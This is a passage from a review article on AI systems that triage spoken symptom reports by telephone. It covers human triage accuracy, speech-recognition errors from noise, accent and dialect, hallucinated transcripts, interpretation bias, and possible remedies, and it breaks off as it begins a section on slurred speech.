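# AI triage from spoken symptom reports: errors, refusals, escalation and validation

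## How triage by telephone works, and where AI enters the call

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. In an emergency department, a nurse does this at the door, looking at the patient and taking a pulse. On the telephone, a nurse, call handler or ambulance dispatcher must make the same kind of decision from the caller's voice and answers to questions. Depending on the product, software can now ask the questions itself on these calls, turn the answers into a written record, propose a level of urgency, or listen while a person does the work.

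Who answers the phone depends on the country. Christiansen, Zoch-Lesniak and colleagues (2026), in *Telephone triage in urgent unscheduled primary care in 16 European countries*, surveyed experts in 2024 about care outside office hours. In Denmark, general practitioners and other physicians take the calls without decision-support software. Many other countries rely on nurses. A few use call-takers without clinical training, who usually work under a physician's supervision and must follow decision-support software that supplies the questions and works out the urgency from the answers. Call-takers can often overrule the software, though in some services only to raise the urgency. Chatbots were still uncommon at the time of the survey.

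### What happens in a call

Mr Robson is an invented caller. He is 78, lives in Sunderland in north-east England, and has a local accent. He has had a tight feeling in his chest since breakfast but doesn't think it is anything much. The television is on, his daughter is talking to someone in the same room, and he stops for breath every few words.

Call-takers at the English ambulance service studied in *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2024) first ask whether the patient is breathing, whether they are awake and whether the breathing is noisy. They then start a longer script, the Medical Priority Dispatch System. The study covers 38 calls about patients who were alive when the call began and went into cardiac arrest before reaching hospital. In half of them, the caller tried to explain the problem while the call-taker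 was still asking the opening questions. One caller hesitated when asked about normal breathing, said yes, and then began to describe a woman who had been ill in bed all week and had just fallen. The call-taker accepted the yes and moved on, and the script may not include another question about breathing. Kirby and colleagues picked some of the calls because triage may have gone badly, so the sample can't show how common this is, but it does show that trained call-takers can miss information without any AI involved.

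The next step is to check for red flags, which are symptoms or signs that call for urgent care whatever else the patient says. *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* (Manten, Melessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dutch protocol for chest pain. The triage assistant first checks the patient's general state, including alertness, skin colour and bleeding, and then asks seven questions: what the pain feels like, how long it has lasted, how bad it is, whether it is changing, where it is, whether it spreads, and what comes with it, such as sweating or nausea. The answers produce a code from U1 to U5, and U1 and U2 mean the patient needs care within an hour. The assistant then sends an ambulance, arranges for a doctor to see the patient, or gives advice over the phone. Assistants can depart from the code after consulting the general practitioner on duty.

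A call that ends in advice should also leave the caller with a safety net: what to watch for, and when to ring back.

In England, callers to NHS 111, the national urgent care line, first speak to a handler without clinical training who uses the NHS Pathways software. About half then go on to a clinician, usually a nurse, who typically calls back and triages them again. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) followed 98,946 callers through both stages, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two kinds of call-taker.

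### Five levels of urgency

More than 70% of US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index. The Emergency Nurses Association maintains the index and describes the procedure in the fifth version of its *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The nurse first decides whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, then whether the situation is high-risk. If neither applies, the urgency level depends on how many types of resource, such as blood tests, imaging and intravenous fluids, the patient will probably need. Finally, the nurse checks heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen, and can move the patient to a more urgent level.

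| Level | What puts a patient there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a lifesaving intervention now | Chest pain with poor circulation and a systolic blood pressure of 80 |
| 2 | High risk of getting worse, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Chest pain that suggests a heart attack, in a patient who is stable for now |
| 3 | Stable, needs two or more types of resource | Stomach pain that calls for blood tests and a CT scan |
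| 4 | Stable, needs one type of resource | A cut that needs stitches |
| 5 | Stable, needs none | A repeat prescription |

Chest pain can be level 1 or level 2, depending partly on the patient's blood pressure, which a handler can't measure over the phone. Mr Robson looks like a level 2 from his words alone, but he could be a level 1.

Some of the handbook's warning signs can be heard over the phone. For breathing trouble, they include speaking in sentences of two or three words, wheezing, and stridor, the harsh sound of a narrowed airway. For stroke, they include dysarthria, which is slurred or weak speech from impaired control of the speech muscles. These are acoustic cues, meaning information that is in the sound of speech but not in the words. Mr Robson's halting sentences may be an acoustic cue.

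### Counting the mistakes

Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. In an invented example, a service takes 1,000 calls, of which 100 are truly urgent.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated urgent | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Rated not urgent | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The service under-triages 10 callers and over-triages 180. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly clears, is 720 out of 900, or 80%. Its positive predictive value, the share of urgent ratings that are right, is 90 out of 270, or 33%.

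The positive predictive value depends heavily on how rare the emergency is. With 10 urgent calls in 1,000 and the same sensitivity and specificity, the service would catch 9 and raise 198 false alarms, so the value would drop to about 4%.

Published error rates need careful reading because researchers use different denominators. The 10 missed callers in the table are 1% of all calls, 1.4% of the callers rated not urgent, and 10% of the people who were in danger. Sexton and colleagues put potential under-triage by clinicians at 1.7% of all calls. But among the 3,003 patients whom emergency department staff later rated as very urgent or worse, clinicians had rated 16.4% as needing same-day care or lower during the call. *Regional Virtual Acute Care Helpline in Singapore* reports over-triage of 39.6% among 397 callers and under-triage of 4.9% among 2,232, so the two rates can't be compared directly.

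Nurses also mis-triage patients in person. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments and found that nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. Although the under-triage rate was low, sensitivity for critical illness was only 66%.

Deciding who was "truly urgent" is also difficult. Sexton and colleagues used hospital admission within 24 hours as one marker, but 63% of the admitted patients they counted as potentially under-triaged went home within a day. Some patients also get worse after a triage decision that was sound at the time.

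### How well people do it

Huibers and colleagues (2011), in *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*, pooled the research up to early 2010. They counted triage as unsafe if under-triage could have harmed the patient.

- Across ten studies of real, unselected callers, triage was safe in 97% of calls.
- Across five studies of real callers with highly urgent problems, it was safe in 89%.
- Across ten studies in which simulated patients rang up with a high-risk story, it was safe in 46%.

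The 97% figure is higher than the 89% mostly because it includes callers in no danger, who make up the majority and whom a service can hardly under-triage. The further drop to 46% probably has more to do with method. Researchers decide the right answer to a simulated case in advance and can spot every departure from it. Experts often review real calls afterwards, when a range of decisions looks defensible and an urgent problem may have turned out to be mild. Huibers and colleagues lean towards the studies of real patients as more valid, but grant that simulated calls allow more objective measurement.

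An AI model tested on simulated emergencies should therefore be compared with the 46% figure rather than the 97%. The 46% is a rough benchmark, because individual studies ranged from 9% to 100%, all are at least 17 years old, and six took place in emergency departments or urgent care.

One of those studies shows how much the choice of cases matters. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008), trained callers made 357 undercover calls to 17 Dutch centres. Six of the seven stories came in pairs that differed in a single answer, which the caller gave only if asked. In one pair, a five-year-old was vomiting, and in one version he had also hit his head that afternoon. Call-takers reached the right outcome in 96% of calls without the head injury and 2% of calls with it. On average, they asked 21% of the questions a panel of doctors considered obligatory.

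The overall score was 58% correct, but that number is close to an artefact. Four of the seven stories needed only advice for care at home, and advice for care at home is what call-takers nearly always gave. Of the 153 calls that should have led to a visit the same evening, 17 did. Any test of AI triage with a similar mix of cases could reward a system that tells everybody to stay at home. (Derkx and colleagues left out cases that needed immediate care, so their results don't bear directly on someone like Mr Robson.)

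Clinical training changes the kind of error made in triage. In the English data, handlers sent too many people onwards but missed fewer than clinicians did. With a rating of care within six hours as the cut-off, sensitivity for a later emergency department visit was 93.5% for handlers and 80.4% for clinicians. When handlers asked for care within two hours, 20.7% of the patients went on to attend an emergency department, compared with 46.0% for clinicians. These figures leave out callers whom handlers had already sent straight to emergency care, so they don't describe NHS 111 as a whole. Among clinicians, who all used the same software, the odds of potential under-triage varied about sixteenfold across the middle 95%.

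Evidence from other services is patchy. Lake, Georgiou and colleagues (2017) examined ten systematic reviews in *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* and judged much of the evidence weak. One of the ten found that advice was appropriate in 44% to 98% of calls, with a median of 75%. For ambulance dispatch, *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* cites a review in which the top priority codes caught 78% to 95.6% of time-critical conditions, with specificity between 15.4% and 83.8%.

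The best comparison with human triage for Mr Robson's call comes from the Dutch chest pain protocol. Manten and colleagues had full data on 280 real callers, 36 of whom died or needed urgent hospital treatment within six weeks. The protocol gave a high urgency to 35 of the 36, a sensitivity of 97.2%. It also gave a high urgency to about four in five of the callers who had nothing serious, for a specificity of 19.7% and a positive predictive value of 15.2%. The 280 were a higher-risk group than the 1,254 people who rang with chest pain in those months, so the predictive value for all of them is probably lower. People following this protocol would very likely send help to Mr Robson quickly, but they would do the same for most callers with a strained muscle. Software can barely improve on that sensitivity, but it has a lot of room to reduce the false alarms, provided it doesn't start missing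 heart attacks.

AI triage tools in primary care have error rates in a broadly similar range. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviewed studies that found under-triage of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage of 8% to 29%, although the studies' definitions also vary.

### Two ways to build a system that listens

A transcript-based system works only from the text of what the caller says. When Mr Robson says he has a tightness across his chest, speech recognition software turns the sound into text. A language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce it) or a fixed set of rules uses the text to choose the next question or an urgency level. Speech synthesis software speaks the result aloud, and the cycle starts again with his answer.

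The later steps never receive information that the first step drops. If the recogniser gets a word wrong, the language model has to infer the right one from context. If it transcribes a sentence from the television, that sentence can end up in Mr Robson's medical history. His pauses for breath are lost unless the developer has added a component that measures and records them. However, a nurse can check the transcript line by line, and when the system gets a case wrong, an engineer can usually tell whether the error arose in the transcription or in the language model's assessment.

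An audio-native model processes the sound of a call as well as the words. Software converts short stretches of the recording into numbers, which the model works on directly. Some of these models also produce speech without writing it out first. The model receives pauses, wheezing and slurred speech, along with the caller's accent and background noise such as a television. Only testing can show whether it makes any use of a wheeze. Wrong answers are also harder to trace without a transcript. Neither this design nor one that uses a transcript can pick up what a nurse would see in person, such as grey skin or sweat.

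Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs on artificial calls in *TriageSim*. They used language models to write 814 conversations between nurses and patients from hospital records and teaching cases, then voiced them with cloned voices in four accents and added background noise. They gave models the conversations as clean scripts, speech recognition transcripts or audio, and measured agreement with the reference urgency level by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On cases with Emergency Severity Index levels, three text models averaged 0.26 from the clean script and 0.25 from the transcript, and one audio model scored 0.27. On cases with the Australasian equivalent, the figures were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.28.

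Srirag and colleagues conclude that weak clinical reasoning limits the models more than mishearing does. That is a fair reading of the text results, at least for these models, which are modest by late 2026 standards. The audio result is much weaker evidence. Cloned voices don't become breathless when a script mentions chest pain, so the recordings probably contained few of the cues that would give an audio-native model its advantage. The study also compared a single audio model with three unrelated text models, which doesn't isolate the effect of the audio-native design.

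### Four jobs for the software

Either design can do several quite different jobs, and good results in one are not evidence for another.

The least ambitious use of AI is routine intake, where the software collects Mr Robson's name, medicines and symptoms, and a person decides what to do. A mistake here is a wrong or missing entry, which the nurse may still catch. In symptom triage, the software proposes or assigns the urgency, and a mistake can leave him at home with advice to see his doctor in the morning.

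Software can also monitor the call while a human dispatcher runs it. *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* (Biesheuvel, Dongelmans and Elbers, 2024) describes commercial systems, then still investigational, that follow the call through speech recognition, check for signs of life-threatening conditions and suggest questions the dispatcher might otherwise miss. A prompt to ask Mr Robson again about his breathing would be useful. But false alarms distract dispatchers, and frequent ones can teach them to ignore the prompts.

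Systems that infer disease from the voice rely on vocal biomarkers, which are measurable features of the voice that serve as evidence of a disease or its severity. Such a system might take half a minute of Mr Robson's speech, on any subject, and return a probability of heart failure. That probability would not show how urgently he needs help. He could have had heart failure for ten years, and the reason to send an ambulance today would still be the tightness he has felt since breakfast.

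## How noise, accent and dialect change what the system records

Routine intake, symptom triage and call monitoring all depend on an accurate record of what the caller said. Mr Robson's accent, the other voices in his living room and his pauses for breath can change the words the system records.

### Word error rate and its limits

Developers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with one that a person has checked, and count the words the software substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). Then they divide by the number of words spoken (N):

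WER = (S + D + I) / N

The rate can go above 100%, because there is no limit on how many words the software can insert.

Suppose Mr Robson's call runs to 500 words and includes the sentence "I don't have pain in my arm". If the software drops "don't", the word error rate is only 0.2%, but the record now describes a man with a tight chest and pain in his arm. If it instead turns "I can't get my breath" into "I can get my breath", the rate is again 0.2%, but the record loses a red flag. Dropping fifty "ers" and "ums" would raise the rate to 10% without changing the medical content.

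Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, collected 298 patient utterances that a recogniser had got wrong. They came from 21 mock general practice consultations and 21 real calls in which an AI agent spoke to patients after cataract surgery. (The agent belongs to Ufonia, which employs several of the researchers.) Two clinicians compared each utterance with its transcript and rated whether the error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. On average, about half the words in these utterances were wrong, yet the most common rating was no change. Word error rate was an inconsistent predictor of the ratings. Measures that compare the meaning of two sentences predicted them better, but still not well.

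Part of that scatter comes from the ratings themselves, since the two clinicians agreed on only 79% of the utterances before discussing them. The sample also can't show how often dangerous errors occur, because the researchers left out every utterance the software got right. They then tuned a language model to do the rating, and it matched the clinicians' final rating in 90% of 50 test cases. But the model needs the correct transcript for comparison, so it can help test a recogniser but can't catch errors during a live call.

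*MedWER* (Behling, 2026) instead counts only errors in medical terms, using a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. In the set of mock consultations that Ellis and colleagues drew on, only 2.7% of the words Behling scored are on the list, so a system could miss every one of them and still have a low overall error rate. On a set of accented English recordings full of drug names, a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, got 23.0% of all words wrong and 30.8% of the medical terms. The medical-term error rate is more informative than the overall rate, but it would not count either of the errors in Mr Robson's call, because "don't" and "can't" are not medical terms.

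*Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) describes tests of 12 speech recognisers on 480 recordings modelled on conversations between bystanders and ambulance staff. The error rate for a whole conversation didn't always match the error rate for the symptoms in it.

### Errors that change the meaning

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, give examples of what a recogniser wrote when they added noise to a recording:

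| Type of error | What the patient said | What the software wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Lost negation | Doesn't see a larger circular rash | Sees a larger circular rash |
| Wrong unit | Can walk three or four flights of stairs before getting breathless | Can walk three or four steps |
| Wrong time | Intense pain for the last two hours | Intense pain for the last two days |
| Added speech | A dull ache in the right ankle | The same, plus a question about blood in the stool and "I take Metformin" |

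Three of these four errors make the patient look sicker. The third one listed could make the patient look less sick, since pain that began two hours ago may need faster attention than pain that has lasted two days.

Short answers are especially easy to misrecognise. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of research on clinical documentation, reports that systems from Google and Amazon misrecognised sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" in over 90% of cases, usually by deleting or distorting them. A doctor may not need these sounds to write up a long consultation, but a triage call consists largely of yes-or-no questions. A caller asked whether the pain spreads to his arm may answer only "uh-uh".

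Some errors leave a sentence that looks normal. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* gives the example of "upper right canine" becoming "upper left canine". The study also tested software that corrects a transcript's grammar, and warns that clinicians may trust polished text too much.

A recogniser that handles a conversation also has to decide who said what, and it can attribute correctly transcribed words to the wrong speaker. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026) points out that it may record a clinician's question as the patient's statement. "Any pain in your arm?" would then be recorded as a symptom.

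### Text that nobody spoke

Recognisers such as Whisper predict a transcript one piece at a time from the audio and the text so far. When the audio contains little or no speech, they can keep predicting from the text alone and produce a fluent sentence unrelated to the recording.

A 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues found invented text in about 1% of Whisper transcripts and judged 38% of those cases potentially harmful or misleading, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The rate was higher in recordings with long pauses. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that long pauses are a symptom of aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. The people most exposed to invented text would therefore include some whom a triage line most needs to understand, and might include Mr Robson, who stops every few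 words to breathe.

Recordings with no speech in them give much higher figures. One test found that Whisper large-v3 wrote something for 40.3% of such clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same model on a different set of clips, so the rate depends heavily on which sounds the researchers choose. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three newer recognisers wrote text for between 25% and 29% of files that contained only noise. A telephone call is mostly speech, so these percentages don't predict how often this would happen on a call, but a recogniser could write words nobody said while a caller goes to find a list of medicines.

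Invented text does more damage than a gap in the transcript. The system can ask again when the software returns nothing, but a plausible invented sentence gives no sign that it needs checking later in the process.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that 47% of staff who answered a survey in a hospital trial had seen invented content in AI-written notes, including drug allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed. A fifth of the staff who had seen invented content said it happened frequently. Because they were reading finished notes, the language model that wrote the notes may have introduced as much of this content as the speech recogniser did.

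### The same consultations with and without noise

Most of the studies above examine only the transcript. Jiang and colleagues traced errors into the finished record, using 272 simulated consultations in English (about 52 hours) on cases involving the lungs, heart, gut, skin, and muscles and joints. Whisper large-v3 transcribed each recording. A language model, Qwen3-235B, then turned the transcript into a structured note with symptoms, safety flags and one of three urgency levels.

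The researchers next mixed noise into the same recordings and ran them through again. They kept the model, its instructions and its settings the same, so that any difference in the notes would come from the audio. They tested two kinds of noise: fairly steady noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic, and people talking. They added each kind at three levels, with the patient's and doctor's speech 15, 10 or 5 decibels above the noise. The speech has about 32 times the power of the noise at 15 decibels, ten times at 10 and about three times at 5.

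Another language model, GPT-5.2, scored each note from 1 to 5 against a list of facts that physicians had checked. A score of 1 or 2 counted as unsafe, meaning the note had at least one error that could plausibly increase the patient's risk, such as a missing red flag or a wrong number.

| Audio | Consultations with a negation error | Unsafe notes | Same urgency level as with clean audio |
|---|---|---|---|
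| Clean | 19.1% | 13.6% | (baseline) |
| Steady noise, 15 dB | 20.2% | 27.2% | 93.0% |
| Steady noise, 10 dB | 26.1% | 25.7% | 92.6% |
| Steady noise, 5 dB | 39.7% | 40.4% | 91.5% |
| Background speech, 15 dB | 34.9% | 66.9% | 91.9% |
| Background speech, 10 dB | 37.5% | 78.7% | 91.5% |
| Background speech, 5 dB | 51.1% | 91.5% | just over 80% |

The mildest steady noise raised the word error rate from 16.54% to 17.25%, an increase most developers would ignore, but it doubled the number of unsafe notes from 37 to 74. The loudest steady noise raised the word error rate to only 20.6%. Background speech was far more harmful. At its mildest, it made two-thirds of the notes unsafe, and at its loudest, it raised the word error rate to 54.7%.

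Jiang and colleagues link the damage from steady noise to small errors with large consequences, such as lost negations. That explanation fits the two louder levels, but it fits the mildest less well, because only three more consultations had a negation error there, while 37 more had an unsafe note. False additions seem to explain more of the unsafe notes at the mildest level, where 44% of notes gained at least one safety-critical flag that was in neither the physicians' list nor the note made with clean audio.

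The direction of this result is easier to trust than the exact doubling. A language model can change its output after a trivial change in its input, and the experiment had no control with harmless changes to the transcript. A single AI judge did all the scoring. The average score fell only from 4.62 to 4.45, so much of the doubling may come from small drops in score that took notes across the cut-off. The unsafe rate was also slightly lower at 10 decibels than at 15, which suggests that the rate depends a good deal on which words the noise happens to cover.

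The urgency level was much more stable than the rest of the note. Steady noise left it unchanged in at least 91.5% of consultations and caused new under-triage in at most 3.3%, or nine patients. With background speech, new under-triage rose from 2.2% at the mildest level to 7.7% at the loudest. One likely reason for the stability is that false findings tend to make a patient look sicker. Another is that the consultations averaged more than eleven minutes, so a patient with chest pain would probably mention it several times.

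But a stable level can still be wrong. The last column of the table compares each level with the one the same system gave for clean audio, which could already have been wrong. The count of new under-triage also leaves out anyone the system had already under-triaged on the clean audio. And with only three levels, quite large errors in a note can leave the level unchanged.

The system also took notes rather than triaging callers. A clinician had already asked the questions and, in normal use, would read the note before signing it. On an automated call, the software may choose its next question based on the transcript, so if it wrongly records that Mr Robson can get his breath, it may never ask about his breathing again. That could make noise more harmful on a triage line than in this study. On the other hand, Jiang and colleagues added the noise after the recordings were made, so the speakers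 couldn't respond to it by speaking up, repeating themselves or turning off the television.

### Accent, dialect and second languages

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers on Black and White American speakers and found that the word error rate was roughly twice as high for the Black speakers. The gap was just as large when the speakers used identical phrases, so the cause was mainly pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar.

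Recognisers have improved a great deal since then, but the gap between accents has not consistently narrowed. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. On each of eight sets of recordings, they compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank significantly over the years in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those the newest system's gap was back at the historical average.

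Picking the worst accent in each set makes the gaps larger than most speakers would experience, and many of the recordings are of people reading aloud. Still, on one set of recordings, the error rate for the worst-served accent was 65 points higher with one system than with another. The two systems came from different companies and had different aims, but a health service that changes supplier could make the same switch. It would need to test the new recogniser on its own callers, because the developers' published tests probably won't reveal the problem. Developers considered accents in only 12 of the 61 evaluations they reported.

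Research on medical speech shows the same pattern, although there is less of it. The best evidence from real patients comes from *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024), which examined recordings of patients talking with their home-care nurses in the United States. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports that Amazon's general transcription service had a median word error rate of 50% for the Black patients in that study and 33% for the White patients. Even the lower rate is too high for triage, so the difference between the groups is only part of the problem. Newer software would probably do better for both.

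*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) found average word error rates as low as 12% to 18% on English spoken with Kenyan and Ugandan accents, but above 25% for many systems on West and North African accents. Medical conversations were harder to transcribe than read speech. Names, numbers and spoken commands were harder still, with most models getting more than 40% of the words wrong. A triage line has to record names and numbers correctly when it takes down an address or a dose.

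Two other recent test sets are more like a telephone call or a consultation, though neither uses real patients. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) has 129 hours of role-played customer calls in 14 English accents, and even models with good average results did much worse on some accents than on others. In *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext*, Schuster, Trögele and colleagues (2026) compared 29 recognisers on simulated German consultations. They built this test set because they found that specific tests for German medical speech were still missing, especially for dialects and accents.

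Average error rates also hide which features of a dialect cause the errors. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, looked at two features in 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. One is dropping the last consonant of a cluster, as in "tes'" for "test". The other is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". Dropping the consonant mostly affected the word itself and barely changed the overall error rate. Leaving out the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance. When both occurred, their effects added up without amplifying each other, although a moderate interaction remains possible.

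The dropped consonant is the more worrying of the two features for triage, despite its small average effect. "Chest" ends in the same consonant cluster as "test", and the triage of a call about chest pain may depend on that one word. Larger or better-trained versions of the same recognisers made fewer errors overall but didn't consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

Mojarad and Tang describe a 2025 study of Mr Robson's dialect, Newcastle English, which is spoken a few miles from Sunderland. Local pronunciation accounted for most of the errors, and local words and grammar added to them. These features predicted errors better than the speaker's age or gender did.

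People speaking a second language also hesitate more. Another 2026 paper called *Beyond WER*, about accented conversation, cites research in which learners used fillers such as "um" at more than twice the rate of native speakers, and Whisper correctly transcribed only 56% of disfluent words. Losing an "um" is usually harmless, but in the English ambulance study, a caller's hesitation before saying that a patient's breathing was normal was a clue that a transcript might have left out.

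Patients seem to be harder to transcribe than the professionals they talk to. In Srirag and colleagues' artificial triage calls, the word error rate was 16.0% for patients and 5.7% for nurses. Among patients, the rate was 19.4% for Middle Eastern accents, 16.7% for Indian, 14.2% for Australian and 13.2% for Chinese. In one call the recogniser transcribed "fall" as "four", an error that could remove the cause of an injury from the record.

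The use of synthetic voices limits what these results can show. The researchers wrote extra hesitation into the patients' lines, so part of the difference between patients and nurses comes from the script. It is also surprising that the Chinese-accented voices were the easiest of the four, because Metzger and colleagues, who used recordings of real people, found Cantonese-accented English to be the worst-served variety in one of their sets. Voice cloning may reproduce only part of an accent. If so, the small difference that Srirag and colleagues saw between triage from clean scripts and triage from transcripts may understate the difference for real callers.

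### When the words are right and the model still gets it wrong

Even a perfect transcript would not ensure that every caller is treated equally. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) used only written text, not speech. They had a language model retell 1,000 written cases from a medical exam in three ways: as a clinician would write it, as a patient with money and work worries might tell it, and as a patient might tell it through family, tradition and bodily metaphor. A separate check confirmed that each retelling kept the original facts. Twelve open models then answered the exam question for every version.

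All 12 did worse on the patients' versions. Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical wording, 54.6% for the patient with money worries and 53.1% for the patient who used metaphor. On average, the patients' versions led to 26% more wrong answers about the same illnesses.

In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia has "no hallucinations" in the clinical version and says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there" in the metaphorical version. Eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis from the clinical wording, but eight of 11 chose a different dementia, one known for causing hallucinations, when given the patient's wording. They treated the denial as a symptom, even though the text included the word "not".

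It isn't certain that the manner of speaking caused the drop. The patients' versions were more than twice as long, often left out the exact age and usually added some medically relevant detail. Singh and colleagues checked each of these differences, which together explain only part of the gap. In 84 cases the retelling included the whole original text word for word, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than for the clinical version. But the researchers also generated the patients' versions with a setting that produces more varied text, and they acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from that of the wording. The three physicians who reviewed a sample found the metaphorical versions the least realistic.

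The models were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters, and most of the multiple-choice questions they answered were not about urgency. Today's leading models may do better, though within this group the gap was no smaller for the larger ones. Tests based on clinicians' summaries probably overstate how well a system will perform when it has to listen to patients.

Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. Asking them to rewrite the story as a clinical summary and then answer from the summary cut the gap by about half, from 9.8 points to 4.7, in the 11 models that could follow the procedure. However, about a third of the summaries of patients' versions gave an age that the patient had not stated, typically eight years off, and 20% to 30% contained a measurement or dose that was not in the story. A triage service that used this method would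 have to keep the caller's own words next to the summary.

Transcription errors and interpretation errors need different fixes. A better microphone or speech recogniser won't stop a language model from mistaking a denial for a symptom. If the transcript omits a "don't", even a better language model can only guess that the caller said it. A caller with a strong dialect may be affected by both kinds of error, getting a poorer transcript and then a poorer interpretation of the words that were transcribed correctly.

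### Remedies and what they cost

The most obvious remedy is to teach the recogniser medical vocabulary. Behling tested MedASR, which its developers trained on doctors' dictation. On the recordings full of drug names, it got 18.6% of the medical terms wrong, compared with 30.6% for the best general-purpose model in the test. On the mock consultations, which included only the doctors' speech, it got 42.8% of all words wrong, about twice the rate of the general-purpose models, and was no better than they were on medical terms. A model that makes this many errors on doctors' conversational speech is a poor choice for Mr Robson, who will say that his chest is tight and is unlikely to use many drug names.

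Training on dialect should help too, but it requires people to record and transcribe speech from each community. Balancing the training data across dialects may not be enough. Mojarad and Tang cite work on Irish in which a recogniser trained on equal amounts of each dialect was still more accurate for some dialects than others. They recommend concentrating on the features that cause errors.

The simplest way to reduce invented text is to cut out silences before transcription. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026) describes a trial of this on recordings of breast cancer team meetings. In one recording, the word error rate improved, but the share of clinical terms preserved fell from 31% to 22%. Cutting silences would also remove Mr Robson's pauses for breath. Aparin and colleagues instead adjusted Whisper's internal activity while it was running,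 which cut the rate of invented text on clips without speech from 86.9% to 27.3% but slightly increased errors on real speech.

A system can also check its own note against the transcript. Jiang and colleagues had the language model attach an exact quotation to each safety-relevant entry. A second pass removed unsupported entries, and a simple program discarded any quotation that did not appear word for word in the transcript. With these checks, the share of unsafe notes fell from 40.4% to 33.5% under the loudest steady noise and from 91.5% to 71.0% under the loudest background speech.

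That is an improvement, but it leaves most of the damage in place because the check can only catch what the language model made up. If the recogniser has transcribed a sentence from the television, the quotation is in the transcript and the false entry passes. The method also deletes entries whenever evidence is missing, which makes the record safer but less complete. A blank may be acceptable in a note that a doctor will read, but on a triage call, a blank where the allergy or the chest pain should be has to trigger another question.

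Reading a few key facts back to the caller and letting them make corrections is the only remedy here that checks the record with the person who spoke. It could catch a lost "don't", a wrong number or a line from the television. But it takes time, and every extra answer is an effort for a breathless caller, so it makes sense to confirm only the facts that would change the urgency. The read-back shouldn't delay an ambulance if the call already contains a red flag.

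The wording of the question also matters. A "yes" to "You have no pain in your arm, is that right?" could mean that the patient has pain or that they don't, and an "mm-hm" may be missing from the transcript. "Do you have pain in your arm, yes or no?" is safer. Hippocratic AI, which makes voice agents for calls to patients, has measured how well its system clarifies and recovers from unclear speech. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports an error rate of 2.0%, compared with 24.6% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. These are the company's figures for its own product, and they don't show how often a clarification led to the right level of urgency.

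Finally, the software can alert a person when its transcript may be wrong. Many recognisers produce a confidence score along with the text, and *TRIDENT*, a proposed system for Caribbean emergency lines, would warn dispatchers when that score is low (*TRIDENT*, 2025). The warning would help when the recogniser handles a caller's dialect badly, but it would help less when the recogniser picks up a sentence from a television, because a newsreader may speak clearly enough to get a high score.

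## Slurred speech as both an obstacle and a symptom

Unlike noise or an accent, slurred speech can be a sign of illness. It also makes a caller's words harder to transcribe, so a triage system has to interpret the words despite the slurring and record the slurring as a possible symptom.

Dysarthria is a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control, which can result from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease). Consonants blur, vowels shift, the rhythm becomes irregular and the voice may sound nasal. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) cites an estimate that 170 in every 100,000 people have dysarthria.

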